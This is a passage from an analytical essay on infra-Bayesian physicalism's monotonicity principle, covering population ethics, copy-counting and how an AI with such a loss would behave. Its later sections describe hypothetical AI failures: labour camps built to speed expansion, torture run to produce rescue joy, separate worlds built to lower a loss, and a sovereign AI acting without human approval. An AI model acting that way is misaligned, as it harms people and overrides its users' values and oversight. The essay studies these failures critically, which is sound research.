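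The total view could satisfy the monotonicity principle if its zero point moved down to the worst possible life, so that no life had negative welfare. The rule of total credit puts the zero point there. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which he called the repugnant conclusion. The lower zero point makes this problem worse, because the lives in the large population needn't be worth living at all. Ten different lives with a loss of 0.1 each have a total credit of 9. A life with a loss of 0.99, just short of the worst torment, has a credit of 0.01, so 901 different lives like that have a total credit of 9.01 and count as better.

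Definition 3.1 avoids this result, because the lowest loss among the 901 lives is still 0.99. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also be possible, and that a minimum seemed "less 'extreme' in some sense". But the minimum avoids the repugnant conclusion only by ignoring everyone except the best off. An agent using it would prefer one life at a loss of 0.1 and a thousand at 1.0 to 1,001 lives at 0.11.

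Some philosophers would say that the parents of the miserable child act wrongly whether or not the outcome is worse. A physicalist agent can approximate this view. Its loss may depend on y, which includes the outputs of its own program, and the monotonicity principle compares only pairs with the same y. The principle therefore permits a loss of 10 whenever the agent's program outputs "start the life of suffering", regardless of which computations the universe runs. An agent with this loss would refuse to start such a life itself.

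But the agent would have no reason to stop a machine that was about to start a life of suffering, unless its loss function included a second rule about machines. It would need further rules for all the other ways the life might begin. The agent could not work out these rules from the badness of the suffering, because its loss is no higher when the suffering occurs.

### Perhaps humans are not physicalists

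Kosoy and Appel recognised the conflict in 2021 and listed four possible responses, "roughly in order of plausibility". Kosoy later gave a reader six, including several from the first list, ordered from "boring" to "weird". Two of the six are that the theory is wrong or incomplete. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later changed the mathematics, calling the monotonicity requirement "the biggest limitation in the previous formulation of IBP." Another response is that a finite universe can run only so many computations, so the agent has a reason to keep out those it doesn't value. The remaining responses try to show that the principle and human values do not conflict.

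The explanation that Kosoy and Appel thought most plausible is that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be, and it took people many centuries to stop regarding human minds as metaphysically special. If IBP describes an ideal that we only approximate, a mismatch with our preferences is no more surprising than the mismatch between probability theory and the way people gamble.

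We might then need a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Kosoy and Appel suggest that such an agent would have to supplement its physics with a "theory of epiphenomena". An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own, in this case the fact that one copy's experiences, and not another's, are the agent's. Physics can describe all the copies, but a Cartesian agent also wants to predict which of them it will be.

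Such a theory could restore some of the missing preferences. Suppose it gives the agent an equal chance of being each copy. With two copies whose losses are 0.2 and 0.7, the agent's expected loss is 0.45. Adding the copy in torment raises this to 0.63, so the agent has a reason not to add it. The agent could also rank its own death wherever it liked, because the monotonicity principle would no longer apply to losses defined on its personal experience.

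However, the theory of epiphenomena is a kind of bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel developed IBP partly to avoid such rules. The theory also helps only with preferences about oneself, and someone can object to creating a universe of tortured strangers without worrying about waking up as one of them.

The history of science is also weak evidence here. It shows that people were slow to adopt physicalist beliefs, but not that their aversion to suffering depends on having failed to adopt them. Many people who think that a mind is a computation still object to simulating torture, because on their view the simulation would contain a real mind.

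There is also a tension with what Kosoy hopes the theory will describe. In the review a year after publication, Kosoy called IBP a best guess about the type of mind to which all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge. If that is right, humans who kept improving their reasoning would end up as physicalists and lose their objection to additional suffering. One can say that our present values are exempt because we are imperfect physicalists, but then it becomes hard to say why we should welcome the improvement. (Kosoy has also mentioned "transcartesian agents" as a way of explaining or avoiding the principle.)

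### Evolution and the wish not to exist

A commenter on Kosoy's review tried to explain why humans came to have these preferences. Having read Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, the commenter was already drawn to the idea that "amount of existence" is the basic quantity in reality, and thought the monotonicity principle fitted that idea well.

On this account, our ancestors sometimes faced dangers that could reduce their chances of reproducing almost to zero. Evolution therefore produced training signals strong enough to create a part of the mind devoted entirely to avoiding intense suffering. This ordinarily works well, because things that cause intense suffering also tend to kill. As a side effect, it can make a person prefer not to exist, mostly in circumstances where an ancestor would have had few descendants anyway. The commenter suspected that this preference would not survive full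 reflection, and that evolution would never produce a creature that preferred non-existence if it could build brains with unlimited computing power.

The commenter did not claim much confidence in this evolutionary explanation. It is a plausible account of how the preference arose, but evolution also explains why parents love their children and why people dislike pain, and few people give up either after learning its origin. We would need some further reason to think that this preference in particular is a mistake.

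The claim about unlimited computing power is also doubtful. Natural selection favours the spread of genes, and an animal's death sometimes helps spread them. A worker honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal, and the colony benefits. A perfectly rational creature with the honeybee's evolutionary interests would sometimes choose to die. In any case, the account concerns a creature's wish to end its own life, so it does little to explain why somebody would object to a life of suffering in a universe they could never visit.

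### Death and the chance of something after it

Another explanation from 2021 is that death is irreversible, so an agent has never observed what follows its own death. Unless it is dogmatic, it will assign some probability to hypotheses in which apparent death is not the end. Kosoy and Appel suggest that these possible afterlives could make the agent rank death above the worst outcome, as many humans do. Someone who seems to prefer death to torture would then have monotone values and a prior "biased towards not believing in death".

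This works for some choices. Suppose that real death has a loss of 1.0 and that being tortured has a loss of 0.95 however it ends. The agent assigns 20 percent probability to a hypothesis in which apparent death leads to an existence with a loss of at most 0.3. Its expected loss from dying is at most 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so it prefers dying to being tortured. The afterlife has to be a separate hypothesis with its own probability, because the worst-case rule would disregard it if it were only one of several unweighted possibilities within a hypothesis.

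But the preference now depends entirely on the belief, and the same agent chooses torture when the probability is below about 7 percent. A person can be certain that nothing follows death and want to die for exactly that reason. If human preferences depended on the belief as the agent's do, we would expect people who are sure that death is final to be the least willing to choose it, however bad the alternative.

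Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish. For instance, an agent might doubt whether the apparent destruction of everything would really destroy everything. But this reasoning can't explain the objection to creating a miserable life. Under any hypothesis about what happens after death or elsewhere in the universe, adding the miserable life and leaving everything else the same doesn't raise the agent's loss. The average loss over the hypotheses therefore doesn't rise either, whatever probabilities the agent gives them.

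### A simulator or a deity

In the longer list, Kosoy extended the idea that humans are Cartesian agents. If we thought for long enough, perhaps we would become convinced that a physicalist simulator or deity runs our world, and that believing so is "normatively correct for us."

This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a simulator can give a Cartesian agent a very short bridge rule, so an ideal Cartesian reasoner might well conclude that it lives in a simulation. Physicalism could then be the right theory for the being that runs the simulation, while our own values, which concern life inside it, could follow different rules. Humans would then not be mistaken in their beliefs or their preferences.

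But Kosoy and Appel had presented the same inference as a defect of Cartesian agents, one that a hostile superintelligence could exploit. It is awkward to call the inference a vulnerability in an AI but the correct conclusion for a human. Belief in a simulator also doesn't explain the preference. People who have never considered the idea think that torture can be worse than death, and it isn't clear why coming to believe in a simulator should make extra suffering matter more.

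### Whether anyone experiences hell

Kosoy's strangest suggestion is that we are confused when we think hell is worse than death. Perhaps people in hell have no qualia, so there is nothing it feels like to be them. Kosoy connects this with a view of personal identity, natural for a physicalist, on which only your best-off future copy matters. One can imagine that there is always a "dead copy" of you, and that your experience passes to it if something worse than death happens to the person who appears to be you.

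Suppose death has a loss of 0.8 and hell a loss of 1.0. Because the dead copy is always there, the best-off copy of a person in hell has a loss of 0.8, the same as if the person had died. Nothing can then be worse than death, and the monotonicity principle holds. We believe some fates are worse because we imagine hell from the point of view of somebody who, according to this argument, isn't there.

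Even if all this were true, it would only make hell and death equally bad. A person facing endless torture would have no reason to make any effort to die instead. The explanation also seems to make present experience depend on the future. Suppose two people go through the same hour of torture, after which one is rescued and lives happily while the other is tortured forever. On this view, the rescued person felt the pain, because their life as a whole is better than death, but the other apparently did not, because their fate is worse than death. Yet their brains carried out identical computations during that hour, so a computationalist ought to say that they had the same experience.

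Survivors' testimony can't settle the question, since anyone who survives to describe the torture may have had a life that was better than death overall. This rules out the most obvious evidence against the suggestion, but it also means that asking survivors can't produce evidence for it.

### Accepting the conclusion

The last response on Kosoy and Appel's 2021 list is to "bite the bullet" and endorse the odd consequences as correct. This response is more defensible than its place on the list suggests. People have not tested their intuitions on anything close to universes that can never affect us. Gustaf Arrhenius has also proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of conditions that most people find compelling, so every theory of population ethics has to reject something that seems obvious. And IBP at least offers in return an account of how an agent could locate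 itself in the physical world without a bridge rule.

The weakness of this response is that the monotonicity principle is derived from the bridge transform and the worst-case rule, neither of which is about values. Philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion, by contrast, usually do so because they find it hard to reject the claims about value that lead to it, such as the claim that adding happy people, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.

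Someone who accepts the principle on these grounds has therefore agreed to act as if any suffering they might prevent were already happening elsewhere, without any evidence that it is. They have not discovered that suffering matters less than it seemed to.

People actually face some of the affected choices. Two people who both carry a gene for Tay-Sachs disease have a one in four chance, with each pregnancy, of conceiving a child with the disease, which in its most common form kills in early childhood. Some such couples decide not to have children. A physicalist agent could make the same decision because of what the illness would do to the parents' lives, if it preferred the lives they would lead without the child, but it could not do so because of what the child would suffer.

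## Does the principle come from physicalism or from worst-case reasoning itself?

The derivation of the monotonicity principle uses both the bridge transform and the worst-case rule. If the principle comes from the bridge transform, one could avoid it by keeping infra-Bayesianism and giving up only its physicalist extension. In an April 2023 essay listed on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, David Matolcsi argued that this would not be enough, because worst-case reasoning leads to the principle even without physicalism, given one plausible assumption about value.

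### Torture for an ice cream

The assumption is that the badness of torturing n perfect clones of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. Torturing a second clone may make things worse, but not twice as bad.

Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if an infra-Bayesian agent creates a new person and tortures them for a hundred years. The agent has no information about some parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, so Murphy can fill those parts with every possible torment, including countless exact copies of this one. The new victim then adds almost nothing to the total badness. Murphy puts no ice creams there, because ice creams are good, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the offer.

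The result depends on how badness grows with the number of copies. Suppose a single torment is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, and Murphy has hidden a trillion copies of the torment. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, one more copy raises the square root from 1,000,000 to about 1,000,000.0000005. Multiplying that increase by a million shows that the extra copy is about half as bad as the ice cream is good.

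| How badness grows with n | Increase from one more copy | Cost in ice creams | Does the agent take the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first copy counts | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Logarithm, log₂(1 + n) | 0.0000000000014 | 0.0000014 | Yes |
| Square root | 0.0000005 | 0.5 | Yes |
| In proportion to n | 1 | 1,000,000 | No |

Matolcsi says that any growth slower than n is enough, but if it is only slightly slower, the argument needs an absurd number of copies. If badness grows as n to the power 0.99, the agent refuses the deal unless there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ hidden torments, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Letting Murphy hide an unlimited number doesn't solve the problem, because with square-root growth the worst case would then be infinitely bad whatever the agent did, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. The argument works best when badness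 levels off, as it does if only the first copy counts.

Discounting copies leads to this result only when combined with the worst-case rule. A Bayesian in a very large universe might expect a trillion hidden copies of the torture and a trillion of the ice cream. With square-root growth on both sides, the torture subtracts 0.5 and the ice cream adds 0.0000005, so the torture is still a million times as important. The infra-Bayesian agent goes wrong because it assumes there are hidden copies of the torture but none of the ice cream.

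Counting every copy in full would block the argument, as Matolcsi acknowledges, but it has the drawback of favoring repetition over variety. Suppose there is room for three lives, and the best three possible lives are worth 10, 9 and 8. An agent that counts every copy prefers three copies of the best life, worth 30, to one of each, worth 27. In a larger universe it would repeat the same life everywhere. An agent that counts only the first copy would choose the three different lives. When a reader suggested that discounting copies builds in a preference for variety, Matolcsi answered that variety seemed better than filling the universe with one optimal being.

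### Why the theory does not count copies

IBP can't adopt the proportional rule without major changes, because it can't represent the number of copies. If P outputs 1, the manifest facts α are {1} whether one computer runs P or a thousand do. The bridge transform treats the thousand computers as one, because changing P's output changes what happens in all of them.

Kosoy and Appel allow a limited kind of counting. One of their examples is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. The agent's loss can depend on the grid's whole history, so two identical gliders on the same grid can count as two. But running the same grid on a second computer doesn't change the loss.

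Kosoy doesn't regard this as a defect. When Filan asked whether a universe with ten copies of an agent should count for more than a universe with one, Kosoy answered that there is "no such thing as number of copies." Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and presumably still do if someone moves them into the same room. But a single server might calculate every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors, or just have thicker wires. It is hard to say where two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that the number is not well defined.

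Philosophers had already discussed such cases. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) used "Duplication" for the view that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they share one. He defended Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no additional pain, so the pain gives us no reason not to make the copy.

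The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought cosmological evidence suggested. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we did could cause any pain that did not already exist. This is very close to Matolcsi's argument, except that the extra copies come from an infinite universe instead of from Murphy. An infinite universe also contains copies of every pleasure, so someone who accepted Unification would be indifferent between torture and ice cream, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent chooses both.

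Duplication also helps explain how evidence works in such a universe. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few unlucky observers will still measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature because it is the more common experience. If identical experiences count only once, neither reading is more common. A physicalist agent seems to have the same difficulty if the universe runs its program on every possible observation.

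Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping the parts of two identical brains piece by piece. If you begin as one of the brains, you never seem to move across the operating table, yet all your matter ends up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom replied that there are two experiences throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

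A defender of Duplication also has an answer to Kosoy's question about thick wires. Bostrom imagined a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, and divided it in stages:

1. The computer runs the program as usual.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire. Nothing physical changes.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. Someone moves the two halves far apart.

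The second mind appears at the third stage. Before then, current blocked in the upper half of a wire could flow through the lower half, so the two halves worked as one. After the insulation goes in, the halves could process different inputs independently. By this test, a thicker wire does not make a second copy of the mind.

Duplicating each small component doesn't create a second experience if every pair of outputs merges before reaching the next component. Kosoy's server that calculates every byte twice is a similar case. Each duplicated step is much too simple to support an experience, although a second experience would begin to appear if the duplicated stretches were long enough.

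Some cases remain gradual. If the insulation lets signals through at random, or the components are unreliable, there may be no exact point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom was willing to accept fractions of a mind, such as 0.85. That conclusion is strange, but one and two can still differ even if the boundary between them is gradual. Kosoy's examples show that counting copies is sometimes difficult, but they don't show that it is always impossible.

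Someone can accept both Duplication and Matolcsi's assumption, because two identical torments could be two experiences and still be less than twice as bad. But accepting Duplication makes the assumption harder to support with examples of thick wires, because those examples may contain only one experience.

### How much the agent has to leave open

Kosoy replied to Matolcsi that infra-Bayesianism implies the monotonicity principle only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty is wide enough to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP makes the uncertainty this wide so that hypotheses behave well under refinement. Kosoy conjectures that this is important for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

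The ice cream deal shows that the reply is mathematically correct. Suppose badness grows with the square root of n, and the agent has two hypotheses. One allows up to a trillion hidden torments and the other allows none. Torturing the new person is as bad as losing half an ice cream under the first hypothesis and a million ice creams under the second. Because the agent gives its hypotheses ordinary probabilities, it refuses the deal if the second is more than about one in two million likely.

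Kosoy had given a similar answer to a reader who doubted that it made sense to choose policies by their worst cases. The reader pointed out that in the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds and dies. Kosoy answered that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

A physicalist agent can't use this solution against hidden torment, because the bridge transform makes every hypothesis compatible with hidden programs. No hypothesis remains in which the torture causes a loss equal to a million ice creams, whatever probabilities the agent starts with.

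The worst-case rule explains why the agent treats hidden torments and hidden ice creams differently, and physicalism explains why it can't avoid this by adopting a better hypothesis. Matolcsi's argument also requires an agent that cares about things it will never observe. Hidden torments don't affect a standard Cartesian agent's loss, though a torture it watches can count in full.

Kosoy's reply leaves a problem for infra-Bayesian agents that do care about the unseen. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only the visible world, and under such a hypothesis Murphy could fill the insides of quarks with torment. To refuse the deal, the agent needs at least one hypothesis that limits what happens in places it can never examine. Its designers would have to put that hypothesis in the prior with enough probability, because no observation would favour it over the alternatives.

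One reader of Matolcsi's essay thought that ordinary experience would solve the problem. An infra-Bayesian agent soon sees that some things are not as bad as they could be. The chair in its room, for example, is not broken, so some law must be preventing Murphy from breaking it. The reader asked why the agent would then break the chair itself.

An agent that cared about the particular chair in front of it wouldn't break it. But suppose the agent cares only whether there is a broken chair anywhere, and considers one as bad as a thousand. The intact chair in front of it is no evidence about chairs in other galaxies, so Murphy can choose a world where one of those is broken. The agent then loses nothing by breaking its own.

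Hidden suffering works like the chairs in other galaxies. The agent can see that the person in front of it is not in pain, but its loss depends on whether the same torment occurs anywhere. Suppose it gives equal probability to a hypothesis with torment inside the quarks and one without. Both predict an intact chair, so they remain equally probable after the agent sees a thousand intact chairs.

### Worlds that are worse than random

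Another commenter on the essay thought pessimism was usually justified, for three related reasons. An agent's mistakes about the world mostly make its plans work less well. An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value will tend to choose one it has overestimated. And most everyday environments, such as a city or a human body, are already in good order, so random changes usually make them worse.

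These reasons fail when things are already worse than they would be after thorough randomisation. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20 percent on average. A student who always picks a wrong answer scores zero, and would average 10 percent by guessing at random on half the questions. A meteorite shower would make a minefield safer by setting off some of the mines. The commenter's most extreme case was a "hellworld," a world that a powerful agent has carefully arranged to maximise human suffering. Disrupting that arrangement would probably help, but the commenter thought an infra-Bayesian agent would expect it to make things worse.

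That is true only if the agent knows very little about the machinery. Suppose the hellworld has a utility of −100 and would have a utility of 0 if the machinery stopped. If, under a hypothesis, a wrench has between a 30 and 90 percent chance of stopping the machinery, then throwing one has a worst-case expected utility of −70. The agent throws it because −70 is better than −100.

But suppose the agent has no idea what the wrench will do, and the worst-case utility of throwing it is −120. The agent then leaves the machinery alone. A Bayesian would throw the wrench if they thought random damage was more likely to stop a complicated machine than to improve it. The objection therefore applies to the same situations as Matolcsi's, in which a hypothesis places no useful limits on Murphy.

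### An adversary who pushes towards zero

The commenter proposed a modified theory, Meso-Bayesianism, which assigns a utility of zero to the state that an environment would reach if random changes continued indefinitely. Murphy then tries to bring utility as close to zero as possible, instead of as low as possible. Murphy still ruins the agent's plans in a good world, but in a hellworld it helps the agent by ruining the torturer's plans. The commenter did not know how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

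Let a be the lowest expected utility that a hypothesis allows for a policy, and b the highest. The simplest version of the proposal gives the policy a score of a if both numbers are positive, b if both are negative, and 0 if zero lies between them. As a formula, the score is

max(a, 0) + min(b, 0).

The agent's beliefs can still be convex sets of distributions, because the expected utilities that such a set allows form an interval from a to b, but the score poses a difficulty. Kosoy explained to Filan that an infra-Bayesian belief can also take the form of a concave functional, a rule that gives each utility function a score. "Concave" means that the average of two bets scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

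Meso-Bayesianism breaks this rule. Consider a coin about which the agent knows nothing. One bet has a utility of −10 on heads and −2 on tails, and a second bet has these values reversed. Under meso-Bayesianism, Murphy picks the outcome whose utility is closest to zero, so each bet scores −2. The average of the two bets has a utility of −6 however the coin lands, so it scores −6, which is lower than −2. Under the original worst-case rule, each bet scores −10 and their average scores −6, as concavity permits.

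No set of distributions can reproduce the new scores by taking a minimum, because a minimum of expected values is always concave. Taking a maximum doesn't work either. If we change the minus signs to plus signs, each bet scores 2 and their average scores 6. A maximum can't score the average above both bets. Any proof that relies on translating between convex sets and concave functionals would need replacing.

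The agent would also lose its guarantees. Given a choice between a certain utility of −1 and a policy whose utility could be anything from −100 to 0, it would choose the policy, because it assumes Murphy will bring the utility to 0. If Murphy does not exist, the agent may get −100.

Under IBP, every policy would also get the same score with the new Murphy. Each hypothesis contains the contribution with zero total probability, under which every policy has an expected utility of zero, and Murphy would always choose it. To avoid this, we would have to restrict Murphy to full probability distributions.

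With that restriction, we can apply the new rule to the life of suffering S and the happy life H from the earlier example. A universe with neither has a utility of 0, and S subtracts 10. Murphy can still add hidden programs, as the bridge transform allows. The table shows the range of expected utilities, followed by the score, for two values of H.

| What the agent runs | If H adds 3 | If H adds 15 |
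|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 to 3, score 0 | −10 to 15, score 0 |
| Only S | −10 to −7, score −7 | −10 to 5, score 0 |
| Only H | −7 to 3, score 0 | 5 to 15, score 5 |
| Both | −7, score −7 | 5, score 5 |

If H adds 3, the agent refuses to create the life of suffering and is indifferent to creating the happy one. It would therefore agree with the procreation asymmetry, which a monotone agent can't do. But if H adds 15, the agent wants to create the happy life and is indifferent to creating the life of suffering, as it was under the original rule. It no longer minds creating the life of suffering, because Murphy might bring the total back to zero by adding a happy life somewhere else.

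A physicalist agent has to allow for far more than two hidden programs. If the possible hidden happiness and the possible hidden suffering both outweigh anything the agent can affect, the range for every policy includes zero, so every policy scores 0 and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

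## How badly would an AI with such a loss function behave?

Kosoy and Appel called the monotonicity principle the most objectionable feature of physicalism. They said that, by default, the theory would need generalising before it could help with alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its users want. But they asked how much harm the principle would do if it were kept.

Researchers studied this question with a toy model in which an AI has somehow learned its user's loss function. The user's losses depend on the whole history of a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, which stands in for the physical world. The AI has to convert these into losses that depend on which computations run. It uses the same rule as a selfish physicalist agent, but with computed parts of the automaton's history in place of experienced histories. For each computed part, it assumes the worst about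 the rest of the history, and it then takes the lowest of the resulting losses. Each part must be finite and include everything earlier that affected it.

This loss function obeys the monotonicity principle, because running more computations gives the AI more parts to choose from. But if the universe runs only one world, including everything in it that the user cares about, the AI's loss equals the user's. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0.1 to a world where everyone is well and 0.3 to the same world with one person being tortured. The AI will then refuse to torture anyone to get a child ice cream.

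This is consistent with the principle because the loss function assigns value to whole worlds. A world with a victim has a different history from a world without one, so the AI is choosing between two computations, neither of which includes the other. Matolcsi's ice cream argument assumes a loss function that assigns value to each experience separately, so the victim's torment counts as an additional computation. Kosoy told Filan that an agent could care about either programs that represent individual people or one program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it. The principle does much less harm in the second case.

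Kosoy and Appel concluded that the toy AI's choices would arguably be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios. They found two kinds of exception and warned that they could easily have overlooked others.

### Destruction or something worse

The first exception is a choice between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. If nothing runs, the AI assumes that the whole history is as bad as possible, so it always prefers the worse future. Kosoy and Appel replied that if these are the only options, something has probably already gone terribly wrong.

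That reply covers a choice between two certain disasters, but the AI would also misjudge plans that only risk disaster. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0 to a good future, 0.5 to destruction and 1 to permanent torment. One plan has a 10 percent chance of destruction, another has an 8 percent chance of permanent torment, and both otherwise turn out well. The user's expected losses are 0.05 and 0.08, so the user prefers the first plan. The AI assigns a loss of 1 to both destruction and torment, so its expected losses are 0.10 and 0.08, and it chooses the second plan.

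How often this matters depends on what counts as destruction. If the user's loss function describes the world in terms of physics, a universe without people still has a history, and the AI can rank human extinction wherever the user does. If the loss function describes the world in terms of people, as Kosoy and Appel suspect ours do, no computation it depends on runs after the last person dies, so extinction is as bad as the worst possible future.

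An agent that fears destruction this much might also become obsessed with unlikely dangers. One example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. In discussions with Matolcsi, Kosoy suggested that vacuum collapse is either impossible or inevitable, so an agent would gain nothing by trying to avoid it. Even if this is right, the agent might still become obsessed with dangers whose probability it can change.

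### Separate worlds

In the second exception, the AI creates several disconnected worlds, at least one good and some bad. Its loss is the lowest among those worlds, so the bad ones don't count. Kosoy and Appel thought an AI would usually have no incentive to do this, but in a footnote they described a case where it would.

Suppose an AI serves two users, Alice and Bob, and tries to minimise the sum of their losses. It can build one shared world, to which each would assign a loss of 0.3, or a separate world for each. Alice assigns a loss of 0.1 to her own world and 0.9 to Bob's, because his contains things she considers atrocities. Bob assigns 0.1 to his own world and 0.9 to hers for the same reason.

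| What the AI builds | Sum of losses according to the AI | Sum if each user cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| One shared world | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two separate worlds | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The AI builds the separate worlds because it thinks each user will be content with the better one. An AI that serves a whole society has many users who disagree, so this case may be more common than its place in a footnote suggests.

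Even when there is only one user, the lowest-loss rule seems to give the AI an incentive to simulate a better world instead of improving the user's. Suppose the user's world has a loss of 0.4 and would be slow to improve, but the AI can simulate another world with a loss of 0.1. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent values a simulation of something as much as the thing itself. Once the simulation has run, the AI's loss is therefore at most 0.1, whatever happens to the user.

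This problem is limited because the AI assumes the worst about everything a simulation leaves out, so the simulation has to cover everything the user's loss function depends on. No computer could do that for a user who cared about the entire universe, but it might be possible if the user cared only about a thousand years on one planet.

### A budget of ten units

Kosoy's argument from a finite universe also suggests that the harm would be limited. Our universe appears to be approaching a de Sitter state, in which accelerating expansion lets an agent reach only a limited region and run a limited number of computations. Running a bad program then uses resources that could have run a good one, so even an agent that assigns only positive value to programs has a reason to avoid the bad ones.

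Suppose there is room for ten lives, each taking one unit of computation. A happy life is worth 1 to both the user and the AI. A miserable life is worth −10 to the user but 0 to the AI, because the monotonicity principle rules out negative values.

| How the AI uses the ten units | Value to the AI | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ten happy lives | 10 | 10 |
| Nine happy lives, one unit idle | 9 | 9 |
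| Nine happy lives, one miserable life | 9 | −1 |

The AI chooses ten happy lives, as the user would. But it regards the miserable life as no worse than an idle computer, and objects to suffering only because suffering takes up space.

The argument also needs a loss function that adds up the value of different lives. Under the lowest-loss rule, one excellent life can be enough, and filling the other nine units with torment then doesn't increase the loss, unless the AI could have used them to make a single larger world that was better still. So the toy model and the budget argument rely on different loss functions. The one in the toy model gives the AI a reason to protect people within a world, but not to prevent bad worlds elsewhere. The one in the budget argument gives it a weak reason to avoid misery anywhere.

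Kosoy argues that infinite universes tend to run every possible computation, so nothing a physicalist agent does in one changes its loss. Even an agent that is 99 percent sure it lives in such a universe would therefore base all its choices on the 1 percent chance that it doesn't. It would act as though the universe were finite, and would still have to decide how to use limited resources.

### Suffering as a by-product or a means

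The budget argument works when the AI can replace a miserable life with a happy one, but it fails when preventing the misery uses more resources than it frees.

Suppose the most efficient way to run nine happy lives also produces a miserable life in the tenth unit. A second method avoids this but needs two units for extra machinery, leaving room for only eight happy lives. The AI values the outcomes at 9 and 8, so it chooses the first method, while the user values them at −1 and 8 and would choose the second. In general, the AI will give up at most one unit to prevent the miserable life, because preventing it frees only one unit, whereas the user would rather leave all ten units idle than let it happen.

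Suffering can also be useful to the AI. A labour camp might take up one unit but let the AI expand faster and gain three more. The AI would then have room for twelve happy lives instead of ten, so it would build the camp. The user would value the twelve happy lives and the suffering in the camp at only 2 in total.

Matolcsi gave a more vivid version of this objection in a longer review of infra-Bayesianism. An IBP agent would have no objection to putting everyone on Earth in horrible labour camps if this slightly sped up the construction of self-replicating space probes, because the probes could then reach more of the universe and fill it with happy computations billions of years later. The reachable universe is finite, and the expansion of space puts more galaxies out of reach the longer the AI waits, so an agent that cares only about opportunity costs has a strong reason to hurry.

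Matolcsi also expected trouble once the AI had run most of the ordinary pleasant experiences. Repeating them would add little, and under IBP an exact repetition adds nothing. The AI might then look for unusual pleasures, such as the joy of rescuing somebody from a torture chamber. It could run the torture as well to produce that joy, and the only downside for the AI would be the space the torture took up. It might even run the pleasure that the Marquis de Sade took in hurting people.

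As a possible remedy, Matolcsi considered treating the whole episode as one computation with a value of zero. But running the whole episode also runs the rescuer's experience, so under the monotonicity principle the episode can't be worth less than that experience alone. The AI would therefore have to give the rescuer's joy no value, even when the victim was an actor and nobody was suffering. A loss function that valued only whole worlds would avoid this problem, but it would ignore the bad worlds outside the best one.

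Matolcsi did not think anyone could foresee all such failures. The review even ranks an AI that kills everybody to make paperclips above one that cannot regard anything as worse than non-existence.

### Whether anyone should build it

The question matters to Kosoy partly because a proposed solution to the alignment problem, Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA), relies on IBP. The AI is supposed to infer its users' loss function and act on it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that physicalism makes it easier to define when a robot and a person want the same thing. This is hard to define for Cartesian agents, because each agent's loss depends on its own actions and observations. It is trivial for physicalist agents, because their loss functions all have the same domain, elΓ. But this helps only if human values fit the form the theory allows. If a couple decided not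 to conceive a child who would suffer, an AI limited to monotone losses would have to attribute the decision to some other motive, such as the cost of care. It might then see no objection to creating the child itself if it could pay for the care.

Kosoy and Appel thought the problem might be milder for methods that don't need to learn a loss function, such as training an AI to imitate people. However, Kosoy told Filan that an AI that only makes predictions could still be attacked by hostile simulators if its hypotheses were Cartesian. Imitation may therefore reduce the harm from the monotonicity principle but leave in place one of the main reasons for wanting a physicalist theory.

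Much of Matolcsi's worry concerns a sovereign AI, which acts on its own conclusions about what is valuable without waiting for human approval. Kosoy replied that nobody should build such an AI now on the first set of philosophical assumptions that comes to mind. Kosoy treats the assumptions as directions for research that might eventually justify enough confidence to build one. Even if it doesn't, people will probably have learned a lot. Kosoy also accepted that the arguments against particular objections, including the one from a finite universe, could be completely wrong.

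This is a good defence of studying the theory, but it does not make the labour camp any less likely if somebody builds the AI. Matolcsi supported the research but doubted that it would ever justify enough confidence, because the universe may contain things no one has thought of. If an AI discovered a new reason to care about some strange feature of the distant future, Matolcsi would want it to explain the reason and let people decide what to do. This objection applies to any AI that maximises a fixed set of values, with or without the monotonicity principle.

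By April 2025, Kosoy's side no longer defended the monotonicity principle as harmless. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose mathematics is Kosoy's, calls the original discussion of monotonicity obsolete. It also claims that physicalist agents have an advantage in avoiding what some researchers call mindcrime, which an AI might commit by simulating people in such detail, while planning, that the simulated people really suffer. A physicalist agent can avoid this by using rough methods to learn what it needs without running the full simulation. But it has a reason to accept a rougher answer only if running the simulation can raise its loss, which the monotonicity principle rules out.

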